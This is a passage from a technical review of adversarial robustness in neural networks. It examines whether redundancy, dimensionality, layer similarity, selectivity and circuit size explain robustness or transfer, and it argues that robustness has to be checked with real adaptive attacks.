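Differences between layers of a single network also don't fit the argument. In a standard ResNet-50, Nanda and colleagues found that probes on earlier layers needed only a very small share of the neurons to reach their maximum accuracy, but that maximum was lower than in deeper layers. The earlier layers therefore transferred worse than the deeper ones despite being highly redundant.

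### Fewer directions in other networks

Studies of other networks give little reason to expect that using fewer directions would improve transfer. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares different ImageNet weights for the same architecture and recommends those with a higher effective dimension, because linear probes trained on their features tend to be more accurate on datasets such as Pets, Flowers and Food. *RankMe* (2022) found a similar trend in networks pre-trained without labels, although the network with the most directions wasn't always the best.

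*More Than a Toy* (2022) compared pre-trained networks with randomly initialised ones, using a representation built from each network's gradients. The pre-trained networks had higher effective dimension, but their advantage came from alignment: the labels depended mostly on the strong directions. A layer with 50 strong directions works very well for a task that depends on those 50 but poorly for one that depends on a weaker direction. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) likewise concludes from a theoretical model that some tasks benefit from low-dimensional representations and others from high-dimensional ones.

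There is better evidence that redundancy helps on the task a network was trained for. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept only a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of wide standard networks and left the output weights unchanged. About 100 of 512 neurons were enough to fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly. As they kept more neurons, the excess test error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number kept, as it would if the network were averaging independent noisy copies of the same features.

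But these copies appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training set. A robust ResNet-50 with 63% accuracy on ImageNet is unlikely to classify all its training images correctly, so its redundancy probably has a different cause. Doimo and colleagues also didn't test transfer.

### Image scale

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the differences between the classes are. In their example, two classes differ in only one pixel, which is 0 for one class and δ for the other. All other pixels are 0. A standard network could separate the classes however small δ is. A robust network has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε, so if δ is below ε, it may respond to both classes the same way.

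Enlarging an image makes its details larger in ℓ2 distance. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and Salman and colleagues enlarged them eightfold for testing before cropping them to the size the networks take. Suppose two images differ by 0.5 in one value, and enlarging copies that value into an 8 by 8 block. The enlarged images then differ by 0.5 in 64 places, so the ℓ2 distance between them rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × √64 = 4, which is more than an ε of 3.

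To test the idea, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them again, and repeated the fixed-feature experiments. These are the results for ResNet-50 on the ten datasets other than CIFAR, with changes in percentage points.

| Dataset | Change from ε = 0 to ε = 3, original images | Standard, shrunk images | ε = 3, shrunk images | Change, shrunk images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
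| Caltech-101 | −1.52 | 56.55% | 78.86% | +22.31 |
| Caltech-256 | −6.79 | 42.73% | 59.79% | +17.06 |
| Pets | −8.38 | 53.98% | 69.43% | +15.45 |
| Aircraft | +2.05 | 15.87% | 28.59% | +12.72 |
| Flowers | −4.79 | 66.65% | 78.31% | +11.66 |
| Cars | −4.18 | 13.16% | 24.19% | +11.03 |
| SUN397 | −5.39 | 23.62% | 33.90% | +10.28 |
| Food | −6.59 | 36.46% | 46.45% | +9.99 |
| Birdsnap | −11.25 | 13.85% | 22.98% | +9.13 |
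| DTD | −8.55 | 41.28% | 43.83% | +2.55 |

The robust network is worse on nine of the ten datasets with the original images, but better on all ten with the shrunk images. The best ε for the shrunk images is between 1 and 5 for every dataset, as it is for CIFAR. The pre-trained networks are the same in both cases, so a fixed property of their layers can't explain the reversal. DR depends on the dataset, and nobody has measured it on the shrunk images, but I see no reason why it should reverse in the same way.

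Shrinking the Pets images lowered the robust network's accuracy from 82.54% to 69.43% and the standard network's from 90.92% to 53.98%. Much of the robust advantage on small images therefore seems to come from how badly frozen standard features handle blur. Full-network transfer largely fixes this, with the standard network reaching 82.34% on the shrunk Pets images and the robust one 81.87%.

### Coarse features

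Robust networks also do better on images simplified in another way. Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, treated each colour channel of an image as a table of numbers. Singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Keeping only the *k* strongest patterns gives a rank-*k* image, which is usually blurrier when *k* is small. (Rank here describes the image, and has nothing to do with the number of directions in a layer.)

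They tested 1,000 ImageNet images at every rank. The standard ResNet-50's accuracy rose sharply between about rank 50 and rank 100, then levelled off. A robust ResNet-50, trained at an ℓ∞ ε of 4/255, was less accurate than the standard one on the full images but over 20 points more accurate at some low ranks. They also show the robust network making better guesses on a rank-10 image, but give only that one example.

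The low rank of enlarged images may explain much of the transfer gain on CIFAR. Standard methods of enlarging an image build each new row and column from weighted sums of the old ones, so an enlarged CIFAR image has a rank of at most 32 in each channel, apart from rounding. That is below the range where the standard network's accuracy rose sharply as rank increased.

Jere and colleagues also trained networks on low-rank images without adversarial examples. Training on rank-30 ImageNet images cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.87% to 73.19%, while accuracy on full images fell from 78.35% to 69.07%. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% even with training on rank-5 images. So learning coarse features can produce a little robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

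Training on coarser images can also improve transfer without making a network more robust. In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ImageNet images that were blurred, or shrunk and then enlarged. Transfer to CIFAR-10 improved by their measure, while robust accuracy on ImageNet fell.

However, a network can score well on their measure by getting worse at ImageNet, the original task. The measure is the network's accuracy on the new task minus its accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the same difference for a standard network. By this measure, the ResNet-50 at ε = 3 transfers to Pets 4.6 points better than the standard one, although its accuracy on Pets is 8.4 points lower. Xu and colleagues also report absolute accuracy, and found that simple regularisation beat both standard and adversarial training in some cases.

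### Distance from the original task

Terzi and colleagues propose that robust features help more when the new task is less like the original one. They estimated how far apart the datasets were using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. This distance correlated well with the robust network's advantage.

With ImageNet as the source, the largest gain from robust features was 26.4 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The largest loss was 22.1 points on Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet. The loss on Flowers was 2.3 points.

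Image scale could explain these results equally well, because the distant datasets in this comparison mostly have tiny images and the close ones have detailed photographs. The tests of networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 are more informative, since all their images are about the same size. In those tests, the robust network was 5.7 points worse on CIFAR-10 but 8.8 points better on clothing, 15.0 better on house numbers and 15.5 better on handwritten digits. So distance seems to matter even when scale doesn't vary. Distance could also account for the effect of scale, since shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again makes it less like the ImageNet photographs the network learned from.

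Terzi and colleagues also retrained the normalisation layers along with the probe. These layers rescale and shift the activations, and contain well under 1% of a ResNet-50's parameters. Retraining them reduced the robust ImageNet network's advantage on SVHN from 26.4 points to 0.9, and on CIFAR-100 from 13.5 to 3.9. The standard network therefore needed only a small adjustment to make most of the relevant information available to a probe. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation in which standard training discards that information.

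### Information about the image

Terzi and colleagues favour the explanation that a robust network retains details that ImageNet classification doesn't need but a new task might use. Their main evidence is inversion, which tries to rebuild an image from its activations in the network's penultimate layer. Inversion starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network produces nearly the same activations. With a robust network, the result resembles the original image, even for kinds of image that were not in the training data.

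This can be consistent with their other main result, that adversarial training reduces the Fisher information in the activations about the image. Fisher information measures how strongly the activations respond to small changes in the image, whereas inversion only requires different images to give different activations. Suppose one network outputs 10*x* for an input *x*, and another outputs *x*. Both are invertible, but if we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the outputs, the Fisher information is 100 for the first network and 1 for the second.

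Terzi and colleagues connect the two through effective information, which is what the activations still reveal after small random changes to the weights. These changes stand in for the randomness of training. They use the approximation

$$I_{\text{eff}}(x;z)\approx H(x)-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{(2\pi e)^k}{|F_{z|x}|}\right]$$

where *H(x)* is the entropy of the images, *k* is the number of dimensions and |*F<sub>z|x</sub>*| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. In the example, lowering the Fisher information from 100 to 1 removes ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3 bits. A robust network can therefore be invertible when its activations are known exactly and still have less effective information.

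However, inversion is weak evidence about transfer. It searches for an image using the whole network, while a linear probe can only take weighted sums of activations. Its success also depends on how easy the search is. Terzi and colleagues cut the search from about 8,000 steps to 200, and got better images, by perturbing the weights once before starting. They add that a powerful enough decoder might recover the image from any layer of any network. In their tests with a ResNet-18, reconstructions were best at an intermediate ε. At smaller values the search worked poorly, and at larger values the images lost detail. Successful inversion may therefore reflect how smoothly a network responds to its input more than any extra information it retains.

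### Smaller probes

Redundancy reduces the parameters and storage needed for transfer, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A CIFAR-100 probe on all 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 has 204,900 parameters, and one on 205 random neurons has 20,600. At four bytes per number, storing the activations for CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images takes about 410 megabytes for the full layer and 41 megabytes for the subset. The amount of computation falls much less if each new image still has to pass through the whole network, because the probe accounts for only a tiny part of it.

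A robust network's higher DR makes it a natural choice for small probes on CIFAR-like images. It may be the wrong choice for detailed photographs, where a larger probe on a standard network can be more accurate. When a probe uses a small subset of neurons, the accuracy losses tend to fall on a few classes, so it also helps to check accuracy class by class.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary redundancy while holding robustness and ImageNet accuracy fixed, and measure transfer. No published study appears to have done this. Xu and colleagues come closest. They varied the training method and measured robustness and transfer, but not redundancy.

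One experiment controlled the size of the last layer's weights. Larger weights let the rest of the network produce smaller activations, which improved relative transfer but reduced robustness. The correlation between relative transfer and robustness was about −0.9. Penalising the feature extractor directly also improved relative transfer, and strong penalties reduced robustness. Better relative transfer therefore does not require robustness.

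Xu and colleagues argue that regularisation, which restricts the functions a network can learn, is the more basic cause. They prove that

$$\text{loss on the new task}\;\le\;\text{loss on the original task}+d_{\mathcal F}$$

where *d*<sub>𝓕</sub> is the largest possible gap between the two tasks' losses over all feature extractors in the allowed set 𝓕, with the best final layer for each task. Shrinking the set can only lower *d*<sub>𝓕</sub> or leave it unchanged. But it may also raise the loss on the original task, so stronger regularisation doesn't guarantee better accuracy on the new one. If the only allowed feature extractor gave the same output for every image, the gap could be zero and the features would be useless.

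Dropout and DeCov would be poor tools for the missing experiment, since they barely changed DR in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained. A penalty on the activation spectrum, like the one Nassar and colleagues used on small networks, looks more promising. Researchers could train several ResNet-50s at the same ε with steeper or flatter spectra, keep those with similar clean and robust accuracy, and compare linear probes on both original and shrunk images. If the networks with steeper spectra had higher DR but transferred no better, redundancy would probably be a side effect of adversarial training. If they transferred better, the number of strong directions would matter, and the losses on Flowers and Pets would need another explanation.

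## What representation structure can and cannot say about robustness

Robust networks tend to have higher DR than standard ones and seem to use fewer directions, but a network with these properties isn't necessarily robust. Adversarial training raises DR, and other things may raise it too. Someone could judge a classifier's robustness from its DR on ordinary photographs, without attacking it, only if DR correlated with robustness in all kinds of networks, including those that had no adversarial training. Raising DR would make networks more robust only if high DR itself caused robustness.

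### Deleted neurons and altered images

DR measures what happens when neurons are missing, whereas an attack alters the image, which can change every neuron's activation at once.

Take the linear classifier from the pig example, which has 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01. Suppose a layer has ten identical neurons that each compute this classifier's score, and the network answers "pig" if their average is positive. A photograph of a pig scores +0.6 in all ten. If someone deletes nine of them, the last one still outputs +0.6 and the answer stays the same. The layer's DR is 0.9, the highest possible with ten neurons. But an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.01 lowers all ten scores to −0.4, so the network gets the image wrong.

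Copies of a neuron protect against independent errors. If each copy had its own random error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average of ten copies would have a standard deviation of about 0.32. But an altered image causes the same error in every copy, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

Now suppose we replace the ten copies with ten neurons that each use a different 1,000 pixels, with weights of ±0.1. The average of the ten is the same as before for every image, so exactly the same attacks succeed and robustness is unchanged. But the layer is less redundant, because each neuron uses only a tenth of the pixels and will usually be less accurate on its own.

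A network can also have a weakness that does not affect its activations on ordinary images at all. Suppose *v* is a pattern of ℓ2 size 1, and *v·x* = 0 for every ordinary photograph *x*. Two networks are identical, except that each penultimate neuron in the second adds 100(*v·x*) to its output. On ordinary photographs the two networks have the same activations, and therefore the same DR, CKA scores, activation spectrum and SAE features. But an attacker who adds the pattern at an ℓ2 size of 0.01 shifts every penultimate neuron in the second network by 1 more than in the first.

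Real photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so this is an extreme case. The dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory are a milder version, since they barely affect a neuron's response to ordinary images but make the network easy to attack. Measurements on clean images therefore can't guarantee robustness, but they could be a useful guide if such hidden weaknesses were rare in practice.

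### Redundancy without adversarial training

The two vision transformers that Nanda and colleagues tested had higher DR after pre-training on the larger ImageNet, without adversarial training. The size of the increase depended on the target dataset. Both versions of each network have 384 neurons in the penultimate layer, so width can't explain the increase. The relative threshold in DR probably doesn't explain it either, because it makes a high DR easier for less accurate networks to reach, and more pre-training data usually makes probes more accurate.

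A high DR therefore doesn't show that a network had adversarial training. It's less certain that these transformers have low robustness as well as high DR, because Nanda and colleagues didn't attack them or any other network in their study. Standard image classifiers nearly always fail under strong attacks, so it would be surprising if extra photographs alone had made these two robust. Someone could check by training a probe on each version for the same task and running AutoAttack on the classifiers.

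DR also varies a lot among standard networks and across datasets, so any DR cut-off for calling a network robust would have to account for the architecture, training recipe and target dataset. Counting features instead wouldn't avoid these problems, because some studies found that adversarial training raises the count and others that it lowers it.

### Dimension and robust accuracy

Some measures of dimension track robust accuracy across many networks, but they don't describe a layer's activations. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For the class "cat", this set contains photographs of cats, but also a huge number of images that look like noise to a person.

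To sample from the set, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping once it passed 90%. They did this with many noise images and calculated the participation ratio of the results, which here is the effective number of directions in which the images vary. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the participation ratio can be at most 3,072.

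A standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust ones. By comparison, real photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10. The trend was similar for ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

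Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of "cat" images extends in nearly every direction, any image is close to some member of it, so a small change is enough to make the network classify the image as a cat. They illustrate this with a flat *d*-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid averages at least (*D* − *d*)/6. With *D* = 3,072, this lower bound is about 470 if *d* is 250 but only 2 if *d* is 3,060. In the real networks too, the noise images had to be changed more to reach the lower-dimensional sets.

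The correlation is partly expected, because the sampling method resembles an attack. Pure noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum. If a tiny change to the starting noise is enough to make a network confident, the final images are still nearly pure noise, and their participation ratio stays high. The results for standard networks fit this explanation, since the variance of their samples was roughly equal in all directions at about 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise between 0 and 1 (1/12, or about 0.083). So a high dimension partly reflects how little the search had to change each image, which is close to what an attack measures directly.

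The fixed threshold may also contribute. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network than for a standard one, and a stricter threshold always gives a smaller set.

The measure also can't replace an attack for networks with gradient masking, whose gradients are of little use to an attacker. A substitute would be most useful for these networks because they are the most likely to seem robust when they aren't. Salvatore and colleagues left them out because sampling from them would have taken far more computation. Results for a single class can also mislead. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the standard network's average.

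*Complexity Matters* uses a measure of dimension based on the weights. It starts with the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. If the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its main directions, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

where *z* is a positive constant. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than *z* and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller. With *z* = 1, curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 give a total of about 2.4.

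Networks with lower effective dimensionality generally kept a larger share of their accuracy under attack. The main exceptions were VGG networks on CIFAR and ResNets on ImageNet, which matters here because most of the DR evidence comes from ImageNet ResNets. In a ResNet-18, one variant of adversarial training lowered effective dimensionality by 24.0% on average, or by 29.3% with extra training data. Within each architecture, a linear fit between effective dimensionality and robustness explained at least 73% of the variation, but only after outliers, mostly poorly trained networks, were removed.

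The robustness score here is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so a network can score higher than another while classifying fewer attacked images correctly. A network whose accuracy falls from 40% to 20% under attack scores 0.50, while one that falls from 80% to 36% scores 0.45. *Complexity Matters* also does not claim that lower dimensionality causes robustness.

Dimensions of images, weights and activations can change independently. For example, multiplying all the weights into one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every image, so its perceptual manifolds and robust accuracy don't change. The participation ratio of the layer's activations doesn't change either, since they all grow by the same factor. But the Hessian's entries for the first set of weights shrink by a factor of 100 and those for the second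 set grow by a factor of 100, which generally changes the effective dimensionality. A correlation found with one of these measures is therefore little evidence about the others, or about DR.

### Similarity between layers

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, looked for signs of robustness in the similarities between a network's layers. They used CKA to compare every pair of layers in wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-50s trained on two small subsets of ImageNet. In standard networks, the layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside each block and low similarity outside it. In robust networks, the blocks almost disappeared, and even distant layers were similar. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the layers of robust networks are less specialised.

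This change is clearly linked to adversarial training, because the blocks faded as ε increased. But the absence of blocks would be a poor test of robustness. Earlier work found that blocks appear in standard networks as they get wider, so a narrow standard network may lack them without being robust.

Cianfarani and colleagues also used CKA to compare each layer's activations on clean images and on attacked versions of the same images. In standard networks, the similarity was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the last one, while in robust networks it stayed high throughout.

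Attacks on these networks still succeeded. A robust wide ResNet classified 87.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 44.2% of attacked ones. On attacked training images, its accuracy was 98.2%. The network and its weights are the same in both cases, so any structural test that uses only the training images would miss this 54-point drop in robust accuracy between training and test images.

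### Changing the structure directly

If a structural property causes robustness, giving a network that property should make it harder to attack. Dropout and DeCov barely changed DR, so nobody has properly tested this prediction for DR. The closest experiments changed how strongly single neurons respond to particular classes, or how many directions a layer uses.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measured each neuron's preference for one class with a selectivity index:

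$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>−max</sub> is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for pigs and 0.1 for all the other classes has an index of 0.8. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewarded either high or low selectivity. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, using 20 random starts for most settings.

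Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to ordinary image damage such as noise and blur, but they lost more accuracy under adversarial attack. In a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, lower selectivity raised accuracy on damaged images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 kinds of damage. Adversarial training raised selectivity, and stronger training attacks raised it more.

The result for attacks is less secure than the one for image damage. Leavitt and Morcos used a single-step attack and a PGD attack with a limit of 16/255. The PGD attack moved in steps of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 40 steps change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about 1/255, and reaching the limit would take more than 600. They did check for gradient masking and found it couldn't fully explain the robustness of the highly selective networks. These networks' outputs also changed less when the image changed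 very slightly, which supports the result at least for weak attacks.

The rise in selectivity can be consistent with the finding that robust networks spread information more redundantly. If each of 2,048 neurons responds to only one of ten classes, there are about 205 neurons per class, and a random 10% of the layer includes about 20 of them. Every neuron is as selective as possible, yet the layer is highly redundant. With 1,000 classes, there would be only about two neurons per class, and a random 10% would include neither about 81% of the time. Selectivity and DR are therefore most likely to conflict on tasks with many classes.

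Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, tried to make networks robust by reducing the number of directions that a layer's activations occupy. During training, they added a side branch that reconstructed the activations using at most 100 directions. A penalty on the reconstruction error pushed the activations themselves into a small number of directions, and a second penalty kept the network from shrinking them to zero. They trained the networks only on clean images.

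The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD attacks in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column uses attack images generated using the standard network.

| Attack limit | Standard, attacked directly | Low-rank, attacked directly | Low-rank, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

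These figures suggest that the direct attacks were too weak. With the same dataset, limit and number of steps, the standard network that Cianfarani and colleagues trained had 0% robust accuracy, while this one still had 31%. Making the limit two and a half times larger lowered the low-rank network's accuracy by only 2 points. The strongest evidence is that the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one. An attacker with full access to the low-rank network could also use the transferred images, so its true robust accuracy at 20/255 is at most 20.6%, not 76.6%. The likely explanation is gradient masking, even though Sanyal and colleagues had included the transferred attacks to rule it out.

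ResNet-18 doesn't show this warning sign, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 also rose much less, from 26.7% to 31.3%, or to 37.6% with the penalty on two layers. In the standard networks, most of the last layer's variance was already in about ten directions, so a low dimension there doesn't distinguish robust networks from standard ones.

More recently, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues used stronger attacks and found the opposite effect (*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They trained networks whose weights were easy to compress, either because a few neurons had much larger weights than the rest or because a few directions dominated each weight matrix. Both kinds of compressibility made the networks easier to attack.

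If the overall size of a layer's weights is fixed, concentrating them in fewer directions lets the layer amplify those directions more. Suppose a layer amplifies its input along 100 perpendicular directions, each by a factor of 1. The overall size of its weights is then √(100 × 1²) = 10. A layer of the same overall size that uses only four directions can amplify each by a factor of 5, because √(4 × 5²) is also 10. An attacker who aligns a change to the input with one of those four directions gets five times the effect that a change of the same size would have in the first layer.

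Barsbey and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, holding the overall size of its first layer's weights constant. As they made the weights more compressible, attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the activations more, and robust accuracy fell sharply. They found similar losses in larger convolutional networks and vision transformers, even under adversarial training. The losses also appeared in transfer, when they fitted a linear probe for CIFAR-10 to the frozen features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

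This is consistent with the evidence that adversarial training reduces the number of directions the activations use, because adversarial training can also favour directions that respond little to small changes in the image. A penalty that only reduces the number of directions doesn't select for low sensitivity, and may leave the network with a few very sensitive ones. The two studies also restricted different things, activations in Sanyal and colleagues' and weights in Barsbey and colleagues'. Neither study gives good evidence that using fewer directions is enough to make a network robust.

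### Simpler features and larger circuits

A network's structure can be "simple" in more than one sense. Elimadi's most robust GPT-2 model used fewer SAE features than the standard one to identify which of two people a sentence refers to. All the models got between 99.4% and 99.6% of the sentences right, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in structure. The remaining question was whether the robust model also needed fewer internal connections.

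Elimadi treated each model as a graph of 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, and ranked the connections by their estimated importance. The top *k* connections carried their normal signals, while the others carried signals from a sentence with the two names swapped. These *k* connections form a circuit, whose faithfulness is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal})-Y(\text{swapped})}$$

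where *Y* is how much higher the model scores the correct name than the wrong one. If *Y* is 4 with all the normal signals, −4 with all the swapped ones and 2.4 with the circuit, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 80%. The table gives the smallest circuit tested that reached each level.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Most robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
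| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model has simpler features, but its circuit is smaller than the standard model's only when the circuits have to reproduce almost all of each model's behaviour. When they have to reproduce only 85%, there is no difference in size. At 70%, the standard model's circuit is smaller, which would suggest that the standard model is simpler.

Circuit size also doesn't show how robust a model is. All six adversarially trained models needed 2,000 connections to reach 95% faithfulness, although a ten-step attack raised their loss by anywhere from 0.36 to 0.66 (compared with 1.64 for the standard model). Two of the six failed a check for gradient masking because the ten-step attack did noticeably more damage than a single-step one. Elimadi could identify these two only by attacking them.

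### Testing by attack

A security assessment therefore has to attack the model itself. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, even this gives only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy. Nobody can try every allowed alteration, and a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

AutoAttack is a good minimum for ordinary classifiers, but it uses the same four attacks on every model. A strong assessment also needs adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the model and its defences. If a defence makes gradients uninformative, for example, an adaptive attack might take gradients from a similar undefended network or search without gradients. The tester should also check that attacks do more damage with more steps and larger perturbation limits, and that accuracy falls to nearly zero when the limit is very large. The low-rank ResNet-50 would have raised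 doubts because its accuracy hardly fell as the limit grew, and because attack images made on another network lowered its accuracy more than the direct attack did.

Knowing a model's structure can help testers design these attacks. If a few directions dominate a layer, as in the compressible networks that Barsbey and colleagues trained, testers can search for alterations that push activations along those directions. Failing to find dominant directions wouldn't show that the model was safe.

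The attacks also have to target the classifier that people will use. A linear probe on 205 neurons from a robust ResNet-50 is a new classifier, so its robustness has to be tested separately. Nanda and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy such probes keep, but not how much robust accuracy.
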